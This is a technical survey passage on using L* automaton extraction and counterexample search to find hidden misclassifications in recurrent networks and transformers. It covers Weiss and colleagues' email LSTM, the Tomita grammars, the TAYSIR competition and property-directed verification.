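The email LSTM is the clearest of these cases because it had made no mistakes on a held-out test set. The valid string that Weiss and colleagues supplied at the start was 0@m.com. The search then found seven more counterexamples in a total of about 26 seconds:

| String | Search time, seconds | Hypothesis | Network | Target | Which is wrong? |
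|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0@m.com | supplied | rejects | accepts | accepts (as listed) | hypothesis |
| @@y.net | 2.93 | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
| **25.net** | 1.60 | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| **5x.nem** | 2.34 | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| 0ch.nom | 8.01 | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
| 9s.not | 3.29 | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
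| **2hs.net** | 3.56 | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| @cp.net | 4.43 | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |

The network misclassifies three of the seven strings, and none of those three contains an @. It correctly rejects the other four, which the hypothesis accepts.

The supplied string, 0@m.com, starts with a digit, which the printed pattern rules out. It also has only one symbol on each side of the @, whereas the generator that Weiss and colleagues describe produces at least two. They took the string from the training set, so the actual training data must have differed somewhat from the description. The three errors are still errors despite this discrepancy, and 5x.nem also lacks an allowed ending.

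The network does not simply ignore the @. After L\* learned that the network accepts 25.net and 5x.nem, it proposed hypotheses that also accepted 0ch.nom and 9s.not, which the network rejects. All three accepted strings begin with a digit and have ".ne" near the end, but three strings are too few to establish what rule the network follows.

### Why random sampling missed them

In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the supplied string. Two of the three network errors end in .net. The chance that a uniformly random string over 38 symbols ends in those four is

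$$\frac{1}{38^4} = \frac{1}{2{,}085{,}136},$$

or about one in 2.1 million. The ending .nem is equally rare. By the time the sampler has tried 1,000 strings of every length up to 100, it has had less than a 5% chance of drawing a single string that ends in .net, and that string would not necessarily be an error.

Valid addresses are at least as hard to sample, since they need an @ in the right place and one of a few endings. The hypothesis and the network therefore both reject almost every string the sampler draws, and these strings can neither expose the network's errors nor improve the hypothesis.

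Refinement-based search can build an ending such as .net one symbol at a time, instead of having to draw the whole ending at once. A network that recognizes .net must track how much of the ending it has read, so its state vector should change after each symbol. The search keeps extending the string as long as each change puts the vector in a new region.

Drawing strings from the email generator would avoid most of the junk, but the 2,000 test strings were already such a sample, and the network classified them all correctly. Uniform sampling works for simpler languages. With up to 1,000 samples per query, it let L\* extract the correct automaton for every Tomita grammar.

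The k-means baseline also failed on the email network. Even with up to 100 clusters, it returned an automaton that rejects every string. This automaton correctly classifies half of the training set and nearly all uniformly random strings, so it would score very well if tested only on random strings.

### The 134-state automaton

After 178 seconds, L\* proposed a DFA with 134 states for the email network. The search returned a counterexample 4.43 seconds later, which matches the time listed for @cp.net. L\* was still processing this counterexample when time ran out.

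The printed email pattern needs only 13 states: four for the part before the first full stop, seven for incomplete endings, one for a complete address and a dead state. Allowing a digit at the start does not change the number. A hypothesis larger than the target's minimal DFA proves that the network makes errors, so the 134-state hypothesis would have shown that this network was wrong even if nobody had looked at individual strings.

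The automaton does not reliably describe what the network does. Weiss and colleagues report that its accuracy on the training set was nearly random, or about 50%, since half of those strings were valid. The network classified all of them correctly, so the automaton disagreed with it on roughly half.

Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behavior was too complicated for any small DFA. They may be right, but an unfinished extraction can't establish it. None of the counterexamples had more than seven symbols, while the addresses from the generator they describe have at least nine. L\* therefore had little data on strings like the valid ones in the training set and had to extrapolate. The 38-symbol alphabet also slows extraction. Each new state adds one row per symbol to the observation table, so 134 states require more than 5,000 rows, and L\* has to fill in each row for every ending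 it uses.

A large automaton can describe its network well. The 118-state automaton for the counting network agreed with it on all the training strings and on at least 99.9% of the random samples at every length tested. For the JSON network, L\* reached a 441-state automaton that agreed with the network on every string in both comparisons. In those two cases, the automata with extra states accurately imitated the networks, including their errors. In the email case, the extra states show that the network makes errors, but not how many.

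### How common such errors were

Weiss and colleagues call these cases "annoyingly frequent". They report finding many simple misclassified strings in many networks with 100% training and test accuracy, and conclude that test results need "extreme caution". They do not say how many networks they examined or how many had errors. The published examples don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers may have picked them for being striking. The paper lists errors for three acceptors with perfect test scores: the email, counting and JSON networks. For the JSON network, eight of the 13 counterexamples that the search generated were network errors.

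They also cite a 2016 study by Gorman and Sproat, who trained an LSTM-based network to normalize numbers. It made no errors on 22 million training examples or 2.2 million development examples, but it made a few on another 240,000, fewer than one per 10,000. This supports the warning about perfect scores, but it doesn't show how often L\* would find errors in other networks.

In the 2018 experiments on randomly generated languages, 36 of the 54 extractions ended with exactly the target automaton. Another 16 gave an automaton with more states than the target needs, so those 16 networks, or 30%, certainly contained errors. The remaining two automata were too small. The true share could be higher than 30%, because the other extractions may have missed errors. However, these networks only had to score 99.9% on the uniformly random strings, so some may have made visible mistakes there, and the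 30% is therefore not an error rate for networks with perfect test scores.

All 16 were among the 36 networks with hidden sizes of 50 or 100. None of the 18 networks with a hidden size of 500 gave an oversized automaton. The larger networks may have learned their languages better. But they also take longer to run, and many of their extractions reached the 30-second limit, so the search may have had less time to find their errors.

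Errors seem to have been less common among the journal version's 180 networks. For these, Weiss and colleagues changed the training procedure so that the network had to give the right answer after every symbol, not just at the end of a string. They report results as averages over groups of ten networks. In 14 of the 18 groups, the average test accuracy rounds to 100%. In nine of those 14, the average number of states in the extracted automata matches the target to one decimal place. In four, the average is higher, so each of those four groups contains at least one network with errors, though the averages don't show how many.

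An undated summary on a website of the Technion, the university where two of the three authors worked, describes the results more mildly than the paper does. It says that L\* recovered the target language in most cases and revealed a subtly wrong one in some. That fits the tables better than "annoyingly frequent" does, because most of the networks trained on random languages gave the correct automaton, although a substantial minority of the 2018 ones did not. The summary is unreliable on the details, however, since it describes the search as random sampling, which is not the method the paper introduced.

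## Tomita grammars: one search finds a correct automaton, another finds errors

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages. For every network, refinement-based search accepted the correct automaton in under a second, and random sampling gave the same automata in about ten seconds per language. These results at first suggested that recurrent networks learn small regular languages perfectly.

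In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) got a different result with their own networks. These networks also had perfect scores, but model-guided testing found errors in six of the seven, all except the Tomita 4 network.

### Testing from the states of the hypothesis

Model-guided testing uses only the network's outputs, not its state vectors. It comes from software engineering, where testers check whether a program behaves like a model of it. An older technique, the W-method, can prove that the two agree if the tester knows the largest number of states the program could have. But it needs about 63 million tests to check, for example, the five-state Tomita 3 automaton against a system with up to 25 states. It also requires a maximum that nobody knows for a trained network.

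Muškardin and colleagues mainly used a randomized version, the random-W method. It builds each test string from three parts:

1. **A string that leads to a known state.** Every state of the hypothesis serves as a starting point equally often.
2. **A random walk.** The method adds a run of random symbols.
3. **A revealing ending.** The method picks an ending at random from a set that separates all the hypothesis's states. For any two states, at least one ending in the set leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.

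The network and the hypothesis both read the string, and if their outputs differ, the string is a counterexample. The ending matters because the random walk may bring the network into a condition that no state of the hypothesis describes, and this mismatch is visible only if some later symbol makes the outputs differ.

For the Tomita 3 automaton, the strings that lead to the five states are the empty string, 1, 10, 100 and 101. The endings can be the empty string, 0 and 10. One possible test joins 100, the random walk 001 and the ending 0 to make 1000010. The automaton rejects this string because its second 1 stands alone and a single 0 follows. If the network accepts it, the string is a counterexample.

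The transition-focus method is a variant that Muškardin and colleagues designed with balanced parentheses in mind. It starts from the empty string and adds one symbol at a time. With probability $p$ it picks a symbol that leaves the hypothesis in its current state, and otherwise it picks one that changes the state. After every symbol, it compares the network's output with the hypothesis's.

In the parentheses language, 26 of the 28 symbols are letters, which don't change the automaton's state. A uniformly random string of 20 symbols contains 1.4 parentheses on average. With $p = 0.2$, the transition-focus method would produce about 16, as long as the hypothesis stays out of its dead state.

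### Three searches on the same networks

Muškardin and colleagues generated random strings, labeled them with the target automaton, and used 80% for training and 20% for validation. They trained every network to 100% accuracy on both sets. They also call the validation score "test accuracy", but they describe no separate test set.

They then ran L\* on each network with three searches, allowing 500 seconds per extraction. The networks in this comparison had two hidden layers of 50 nodes. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

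| Tomita language | Target | Refinement-based search | Random sampling | Model-guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

If an extracted automaton has extra states, the network makes errors. By this criterion, model-guided testing exposed errors in six networks and random sampling in four. Muškardin and colleagues report that refinement-based search found errors only in the Tomita 6 network, and that most of the automata it extracted matched the targets.

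Two entries in the refinement-based column don't fit that account. The Tomita 5 automaton has one more state than the target, which would prove an error. The Tomita 7 automaton has two states. The empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to that language, and L\* always queries them. A two-state DFA that accepts all three can never leave its starting state, so it accepts everything and needs only one state. Either the network got one of these three strings wrong or the entry is a misprint. Neither entry affects the result for Tomita 1, 2 and 3, where refinement-based search stopped at the target's size and model-guided testing then found errors in the same networks.

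*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes the Tomita languages as numbered roughly in order of how hard they are to learn. The errors don't follow that order. No search found errors in the network for Tomita 4, while extraction from the networks for Tomita 3, 5 and 6 produced automata with thousands of states.

One possible reason is that mistakes last longer in Tomita 5 and 6 than in Tomita 4. To recognize Tomita 4, a network only has to track the last two symbols until it reads 000, and every 1 before that resets the count of 0s. Tomita 5 and 6 require a running count over the whole string, so one mistake can affect every later answer. This is a guess based on one network per language.

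### What the size of an automaton can show

Muškardin and colleagues use an automaton's number of states to measure how accurately it describes its network. They reason that a larger automaton should contain more information about the network, because every counterexample makes the hypothesis larger and L\* always builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers it has received. They acknowledge that the larger of two automata may still miss something that the smaller one captures.

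A larger automaton isn't necessarily more accurate. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without making it generalize well, and their email automaton was large but inaccurate. For the Tomita 6 network, the automaton with 15,084 states may describe the network better than the one with 11,975, but the sizes alone don't establish this. A direct comparison would run both automata and the network on the same new strings and count how often each automaton disagrees with the network.

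A matching number of states can be just as misleading. The inaccurate Tomita 5 automaton that Wickramasinghe and colleagues extracted has four states, like the target. Their precision and recall figures match what a network would score if it accepted every string of even length, regardless of how many 0s and 1s the string contained.

These problems don't affect the main finding, which depends only on the extra states.

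### Tomita 3, round by round

Muškardin and colleagues also followed two extractions from a network trained on Tomita 3. In each round, they recorded the size of the hypothesis and the number of test strings needed to refute it.

| Round | States, guided | Tests to refute, guided | States, random | Tests to refute, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | **5** | **1,428** | **5** | **33,929** |
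| 4 | 26 | 11 | 21 | 20,143 |
| 5 | 39 | 124 | 25 | 30,111 |
| 6 | 257 | 12 | 46 | none found |
| 7 | 291 | 4 | | |
| 8 | 316 | 9 | | |
| 9 | 346 | 13 | | |
| 10 | 431 | end of run | | |

Both searches reached the correct five-state DFA in round 3, after no more than 13 tests, so the next counterexample had to be a network error. Model-guided testing found one after 1,428 tests, and random sampling found one after 33,929.

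Model-guided testing needed only 173 tests to find the next six counterexamples. Muškardin and colleagues count these as network errors too, but some may be mistakes in the hypothesis, which no longer matched the target.

The random run gives a rough idea of how rare the errors were. If one test in about 34,000 exposes an error, the network's accuracy on such strings is around 99.997%, and a test set of 1,000 strings from the same distribution would have a 97% chance of exposing no errors. The same is true of the 1,000 random strings that Weiss and colleagues allowed per query, so random sampling on that scale would probably have accepted the correct automaton for this network too.

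This estimate rests on a single wait, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The same caution applies to the gap between the two searches in round 3. If both were equally good at finding the first error, random sampling would fall this far behind by chance about 4% of the time. But Muškardin and colleagues say they repeated their experiments and chose examples close to the average case, and the other search has the same advantage in the later rounds.

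The individual runs still varied a lot. In another guided extraction for Tomita 3, the two hypotheses after the correct one had 60 and 350 states, compared with 26 and 39 here.

The random run also can't have used the published settings. Muškardin and colleagues set the number of random tests with a formula meant to limit the final automaton's error rate. Their error tolerance of 0.001 and failure probability of 0.01 allow about 6,700 tests in round 3. With that limit, the search would have accepted the correct DFA long before test 33,929. Reaching that test with the same failure probability would require a tolerance below 0.0002.

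The published settings do fit the earlier comparison, where random sampling stopped at five states for Tomita 3. The 46-state result therefore shows what random sampling can find with a much larger budget.

### Why the first error is the hard one

Muškardin and colleagues generally needed a few hundred tests to find ordinary counterexamples, but up to 7,000 to find a network's first error. They found later counterexamples much faster, because the hypothesis already contained information about where the network behaves oddly.

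Suppose a network misclassifies half of the strings that start with one particular sequence of 15 symbols. A random string over two symbols starts with that sequence once in 32,768 tries on average. Model-guided testing has little advantage while the hypothesis equals the target, because the hypothesis has no separate state for that sequence. The search can reach the fault only if a random walk happens to produce the right symbols.

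Once L\* has processed the first error, the 15-symbol sequence has its own state. If the new hypothesis has 26 states, about one guided test in 26 starts from that state, where the network goes wrong.

Random sampling starts from the empty string every time, so it can't use this information. In the Tomita 3 run, it took 20,143 and 30,111 tests to find the second and third counterexamples after the correct DFA, nearly as many as for the first.

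This doesn't explain why model-guided testing also found the first error faster. Tomita 3's dead state may be part of the reason. About nine in ten random strings of 20 symbols end up there, so most random tests spend much of their length in a state where nothing should change. Guided tests start equally often from each of the five states, only one of which is dead. Muškardin and colleagues say random sampling has particular trouble with automata of this kind.

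String length may also explain part of the difference. The random tests had 4 to 20 symbols, but a guided test can be longer because it adds a walk and an ending to a string that already reaches a known state. If the network's errors are mostly on long strings, longer tests will find more of them even without guidance. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of guidance.

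### Were the errors just on longer strings?

Muškardin and colleagues report that all seven networks generalized very accurately within the length range of their training strings, and give this as the reason refinement-based search settled on the target automata. This accuracy suggests that most of the errors were on strings longer than the training strings, which would make the errors less surprising.

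It doesn't prove that all of them were, since "very accurately" allows for some errors on shorter strings. Muškardin and colleagues describe the training strings only as having various lengths, and for the Tomita networks they report test counts and automaton sizes but not the misclassified strings. If the random tests always had 4 to 20 symbols, the misclassified strings that random sampling found were at most 20 symbols long. That is still short compared with the strings of up to 100 symbols that Weiss and colleagues used for training.

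Errors outside the training lengths can also occur on very short strings. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on Tomita 2 with strings of 1 to 15 symbols, then tested them on every string of up to 15 symbols. Both networks had 99% accuracy and perfect precision, but their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.93. Wickramasinghe and colleagues suggest these networks failed to capture the language.

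Both networks seem to have made a much smaller error. Tomita 2 contains only eight strings of up to 15 symbols, including the empty string, so a network that accepts seven of them and nothing else has an F1 score of 0.93. The extracted automata, which agreed with their networks, have four states. Removing one of the eight strings from the language gives a four-state DFA only if that string is the empty one. The networks therefore seem to have learned the rule and misclassified only the empty string, the one string shorter than their training range.

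### Parentheses networks tested again

Muškardin and colleagues also trained networks on balanced parentheses, generating the data from a DFA that allows up to five levels of nesting. They extracted an automaton with refinement-based search or random sampling, then tried to refute it with model-guided testing. They repeated the experiment with deeper nesting limits and got similar results.

| Search that accepted the automaton | Counterexamples it had found | Refutation by random-W | Refutation by transition-focus |
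|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement-based | `))` and `(())` | 0.4 to 4.8 seconds | 0.01 to 0.03 seconds |
| Random sampling | `dnhugps)bch)` and `om(a(jvu))` | 15 to 354 tests | 1 to 14 tests |

For each of the four combinations, the paper lists six strings that refute the automaton. Against the automaton from random sampling, the random-W method needed an average of 166 tests per string. The transition-focus method needed about seven, so knowing which symbols matter greatly reduced the number of tests.

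These refutations mostly expose faults in the automata. Of the 24 strings, 23 are balanced, all with at least three levels of nesting. The two earlier searches had each encountered nesting only to depth 2. If the resulting automata were correct to that depth, as the hypotheses of Weiss and colleagues were at the same stage, they wrongly rejected these 23 strings and the networks correctly accepted them.

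The exception is `a((j)))e)(((`, which the transition-focus method found in 0.02 seconds. Its third closing parenthesis has no partner, so nothing added afterwards can balance the string. A correct depth-2 automaton rejects it, which means the network accepted it. Muškardin and colleagues say that counterexamples from this method are often network errors, but this is the only network error among the strings they list.

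The experiment is better evidence that the other searches stop too early. Refinement-based search reached depth 8 on both parentheses networks of Weiss and colleagues, but here it accepted an automaton after a single nested example. The network could handle more nesting than that, since it correctly classified a balanced string with five levels.

### Different networks, compatible results

The clean Tomita extractions and the later errors come from networks with quite different training:

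| | Weiss and colleagues | Muškardin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GRU with one layer of 50 | GRUs and LSTMs, with two layers of 50 in the main comparison |
| Training strings | 5,000, with 1 to 100 symbols | random, of various lengths |
| Correct answer required | after every symbol | for the whole string |

Weiss and colleagues also chose training strings that tended to stay out of dead states, so the outcome of more strings still depended on later symbols. When a network must give an answer after every symbol, a 100-symbol string tests it at 100 different lengths. This kind of training makes hidden errors less likely, and the seven GRUs may have had none.

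Their extractions can't show whether the seven GRUs had errors, however. Muškardin and colleagues ran both searches on the same networks, and for Tomita 3, refinement-based search accepted the correct automaton for a network that had errors. A correct automaton from that search is therefore only weak evidence that the network is correct. Someone would have to run model-guided testing on the seven GRUs to find out whether they had errors.

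Several teams have had trouble training networks on Tomita 6. Weiss and colleagues' first network for it reached only 78% validation accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, and they had to change the settings and train again. In 2025, Slimi and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for their networks on the other six languages and 99.89% on Tomita 6.

Slimi and colleagues' result for Tomita 6 also shows how an extraction can hide known errors. They did not search for counterexamples, and they report that all seven automata agreed with their networks 100% of the time. The Tomita 6 automaton has three states, the same number as the target. If it is the target automaton, it can't agree with the network on the strings the network gets wrong. If it is a different three-state automaton, it should disagree with the target on far more than 0.11% of strings. The most likely explanation is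 that the strings used to measure agreement included none of the network's errors.

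## Searches on competition networks, against stated properties, and on transformers

In the cases so far, researchers searched for errors in networks they had trained themselves, and they knew each target language in full. In practice, someone checking a network may not have trained it and may know only a few rules that it has to obey.

### Networks with undisclosed tasks

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition gave participants trained networks without telling them what the networks had learned. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and chose 11 for the track on classifying strings (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). Participants received each network with its validation strings and had to submit a simpler model that imitated it. The score combined memory use, running time and the error rate on a hidden test set. Any disagreement with the network counted as an error,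 even where the organizers knew the target, so submissions were not penalized for copying the network's mistakes.

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won the Taysir 2023 competition using the model-guided testing that had found errors in the Tomita networks (*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, 2023). Mayr, Yovine and colleagues came second using random sampling (*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023). The organizers disclosed the tasks and the networks' accuracies after the competition.

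| Dataset | Network's test accuracy | States, winners | States, runners-up | Disagreement with the network (winners / runners-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 7,708 | about 38,400 | 7.5% / 8.4% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 8 | 9 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 9 | 10 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5 | 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 6 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 18 | 2 | 0.002% / 0.001% |
| 7 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 / 0 |

On dataset 6, the winners first extracted an 18-state DFA using ordinary testing. It disagreed with the network on 0.002% of the hidden strings, or two strings if the set had 100,000, as the published rates suggest. The winners print this rate as 0.0002%, but the organizers' table gives 0.00002 as a fraction, and the winners' other percentages for this track are also fractions. A stronger search then found many more counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suggest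 that the network's training language was regular and that the network fails to generalize to all strings.

Without the target, this is only an inference. The researchers knew that five states were enough for Tomita 3, so any larger automaton proved that the network had made an error. The participants didn't know how many states dataset 6 needed. If its target had hundreds of states or wasn't regular, the network could have been right about every new counterexample.

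The organizers' disclosures support part of the inference. The target was a regular language over 64 symbols, and the network, an LSTM, misclassified about 0.3% of the test strings. But the same figures suggest that the 18-state automaton was not the target either. If the organizers measured accuracy on the same 100,000 strings, the network got about 300 of them wrong, and the automaton agreed with it on all but two, so it must have copied nearly all of those errors. If the two disagree on some other string, either could be right. The networks and datasets have been public since June 2023, according to the competition's website, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, so someone could check the counterexamples against the target.

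The runners-up submitted a two-state automaton for the same network, and it disagreed with the network on only one string in the hidden test set. L\* built it from 129 membership queries, exactly enough to cover the empty string, the 64 single symbols and the 64 two-symbol strings that extend one of them. L\* had therefore probably queried no string longer than two symbols. The automaton then passed a test on random strings of 22 symbols, about 600 of them if the team used its usual formula. The two-state and 18-state automata can't both describe the network correctly, but the hidden test set barely distinguished them.

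On datasets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the extractions ended with small automata that matched the network on every hidden string. This didn't always mean that the network was correct. The networks for datasets 2 and 4 misclassified about 0.2% and 0.1% of the test strings, so their automata must have copied those errors. The organizers had trained both networks on the same language, so the winners' automata, with eight and five states, can't both be its minimal DFA. A stronger search on dataset 2 produced an automaton with ten states.

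That leaves datasets 3, 5 and 7 without a sign of network errors, but the two teams' automata for datasets 3 and 5 differ in size by one state. If the teams counted states in the same way, the automata disagree on some strings, none of which were in the hidden set.

Extraction from the Dataset 1 network gave a misleading picture of the target language, which was regular. The target's own DFA would have disagreed with the network on only about 0.2% of the hidden strings, but L\* missed it because L\* can't ignore exceptions. An extracted DFA with 200 states disagreed on 12% of the strings, and one with 7,708 states still disagreed on 7.5%. Muškardin and colleagues, who had to guess the target, thought the network's language might be context-free, like the language of balanced parentheses.

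The other four networks had accuracies between 60% and 73%, so their errors were not hidden.

### Checking a rule instead of the whole language

People who can't write down the full target language can often still state a rule that every accepted string must obey. In XML, for example, every opening tag needs a matching closing tag somewhere after it. A DFA can check this rule for a fixed list of tags, although no DFA can recognize fully valid XML. A network that accepts a string that breaks the rule has made an error.

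Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, build the rule into the search. Whenever L\* proposes a hypothesis, their procedure takes these steps:

1. **Compare the hypothesis with the rule.** Both are DFAs, so a program can work out exactly whether the hypothesis accepts any forbidden string. This kind of exhaustive check is called model checking.
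2. **Confirm on the network.** If there is such a string, the procedure runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample, and L\* revises the hypothesis.
3. **Sample.** If the hypothesis obeys the rule, the procedure looks for random strings that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such string goes back to L\*. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the rule, up to a chosen error rate.

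The first two steps look for strings that the hypothesis and the network both wrongly accept, which an ordinary counterexample search can't return. The hypothesis can be very rough, because each string is then checked on the network.

In one experiment, the researchers trained seven LSTMs to recognize contact sequences, which are lists of people in which each person met the next, with the meetings in chronological order. The data came from records of real contacts in places such as schools, hospitals and offices. The networks averaged about 99% test accuracy. The rule was that two neighbors in a sequence must have met at some time.

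All seven networks broke the rule, and the procedure found a violation in 0.41 seconds on average. Each violation was a sequence of two people, and each hypothesis had only two states. The valid training sequences had 5 to 15 people, so a test set with the same range of lengths would have missed these errors. Random sampling also found violations in all seven networks, in 0.48 seconds on average, but its sequences averaged about 13 people and one had 71.

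A larger experiment used 30 LSTMs trained on random regular languages over five letters. The researchers wrote 138 rules, each allowing every string in a network's target language and some others, so any violation was a network error.

| Method | Rules broken, of 138 | Average time | Average length of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and checking together | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 |
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 |
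| Extracting a DFA first, then checking it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 |

Random sampling found violations of more rules than any other method did, so L\* wasn't necessary to discover that these networks made errors. The networks only had to reach 95% accuracy on their training strings, and their errors were probably common. But the combined method found much shorter strings in less time.

The way strings are sampled in step 3 also affects how many violations are found. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, compares three sampling methods with a limit of five minutes per run. Strings drawn with the help of the hypothesis exposed 109 violations, and purely random ones exposed 94. The third method favored strings on which the network's output was close to the boundary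 between accepting and rejecting. It exposed only 30, although one might expect most of a network's mistakes to lie near that boundary.

### Pumping a violation

A single violation can lead to many more. One of the networks wrongly accepted `abcee`. In the hypothesis, reading `abce` led back to the same state, so repeating it any number of times made no difference. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated `abce` from 1 to 100 times, added a final `e`, and ran the network on the resulting strings. The network accepted all 100, although the rule forbade them.

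This technique is called pumping. The automated version looks for loops that return both the hypothesis and the rule's DFA to the states they were in before the loop. Repeating a loop produces a family of strings that the hypothesis accepts and the rule forbids, but the network may still reject some of them. The program runs the network on the first 100 strings and reports a "faulty flow" if more than 20 are violations. It found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

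Every pumped string that the network accepts is a confirmed error. The evidence does not show that the network misclassifies the whole infinite family, since up to 79 of the 100 strings could have been classified correctly. Even so, a family is more informative to a developer than a single string, because it suggests that the network fails to keep track of something whenever it reads a particular sequence.

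Khmelnitsky and colleagues found no violations in networks that had reached 100% accuracy on four simple languages, including a communication protocol and a model of an online shop. They took 200 test strings for each language and made up to five changes that shouldn't affect the answer. In the language of even-length strings, for example, replacing one letter with another makes no difference. Neither their own procedure nor two sampling methods found a change that made a network give a wrong answer. These checks covered only strings near the chosen test strings and allowed an error rate of up to 1%.

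### Learning only the violations

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L\* to learn the set of violating strings instead of extracting an automaton for the network. The answer to a membership query is "yes" only if the network accepts the string and the string breaks the rule.

If the network obeys the rule, this set is empty, and an automaton that rejects everything describes it exactly. A single "yes" proves that the network breaks the rule. L\* can then build a DFA that describes the violations.

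The rule can be anything that a program can check, including another network or a rule that no DFA can express, such as balanced parentheses. However, L\* cannot refine its automaton until it finds a first violation. Apart from the very short strings that L\* tries at the start, only random sampling can find one.

One experiment used logs from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many computers. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 4,856 normal logs to predict the next message. Their classifier classifies a log as normal if the network assigns it a probability above $2 \times 10^{-7}$. On 33,600 test samples, half of them anomalous, its only errors were false alarms, which made up 2.65% of the samples.

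Thirteen message types never occurred in the normal training logs, so the researchers checked whether the classifier flags every log that contains one. Every run found logs it failed to flag, and finding the first one took 1.3 or 5.6 seconds on average, depending on the settings. Learning a DFA of these violations took eight to nine minutes. The DFA includes logs in which one of the unseen message types appears among the first two messages.

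The fixed threshold may partly explain this. A log's probability is the product of one factor per message, so a very short log can pass the threshold even if it contains an extremely unlikely message. The researchers derived the rule from patterns in the training data, so it is a reasonable expectation of the classifier but not an official definition of an anomaly.

Mayr and colleagues checked several other networks:

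| Network | Accuracy | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.65% in validation | accept only balanced strings | violations in some runs |
| Online shop | 100% on 16,000 test strings | no purchase with an empty cart | violations, first found in 0.7 to 3.9 seconds |
| One kind of bracket | 100% on 50,000 validation strings | accept only balanced strings | none in up to 240,000 samples |
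| Tomita 5 | 100% | accept only strings in the language | none in about 10,000 samples |
| Cruise control | 99.91% on 16,000 test strings | no second braking without accelerating in between | none in up to 67,000 samples |
| DNA sequences | 100% on the training set | accept only sequences with a certain feature | none in up to 106,000 samples |

The researchers had planted the online shop's faults in the training data to see whether the method would find them. The network still scored 100% on its test set, presumably because the same faulty model had labeled the test strings, so the labels contained the same errors.

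The checks that found no errors tested only for strings that a network wrongly accepts, so a network whose only errors were wrong rejections would pass all of them. The Tomita 5 result is compatible with the errors that model-guided testing found in a different Tomita 5 network, since 10,000 random strings can easily miss rare errors.

Each violation needs confirming on the network itself, because the fault may be in the extracted automaton. This happened with the cruise control network. Some DFAs extracted from it in the usual way broke the rule, but the network rejected every forbidden string that the model checker produced, and a further two million sampled strings per automaton gave no violation either.

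### Transformers

A transformer processes all the symbols in a string together, using attention to combine information from different positions, instead of updating a state after each symbol. L\* can still query it, because a membership query needs only the final answer. Dataset 7 in the TAYSIR competition was a very small transformer with 100% test accuracy. Both teams extracted a two-state DFA that matched it on every hidden string, and neither reported an error.

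Refinement-based search needs a state vector as well. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* uses the vector from which the transformer computes its output. A Moore machine is like a DFA, except that each state can carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". The study trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols to predict which state the target automaton would be in, then tested them on strings of 100 symbols. There were three transformers for each language. These are four of the seven languages:

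| Language | Accuracy on the last ten positions | Average length before the first mistake | Target extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | no mistakes | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested up to depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of three squares | 95% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 46% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

The paper concludes that the method recovers the correct machine whenever a transformer has learned its language. The results fit that, but they also show that the method can recover the correct machine from a transformer that hasn't learned the language. For odd numbers of 1s, two of the three searches returned exactly the target within a quarter of a second, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The bracket transformers scored perfectly on the last ten positions but had usually made mistakes earlier in the string.

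Training without invalid strings caused a different problem. The transformers had no examples of what happens in a dead state, and several of them didn't learn it. Those trained only on strings of 1s got all of the last ten positions wrong in a test that included invalid strings. The extracted machines had no dead state and matched the transformers completely. A test with only valid strings would not have revealed this error.

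The paper also criticizes sequence accuracy, a common score for models that predict which symbols may come next. A string counts as accepted only if the model allowed every symbol in it, so predictions after the first forbidden symbol can't change the verdict. A transformer can therefore score 100% even if all its predictions after that point are wrong.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate each transformer, then extracted a DFA from that network. Their transformers had perfect accuracy on eight of 16 regular languages, including Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, when tested on roughly a thousand strings per language. For all eight, the extracted DFA agreed with the transformer on every string. On another three languages, including Tomita 3, accuracy was 92% to 98%.

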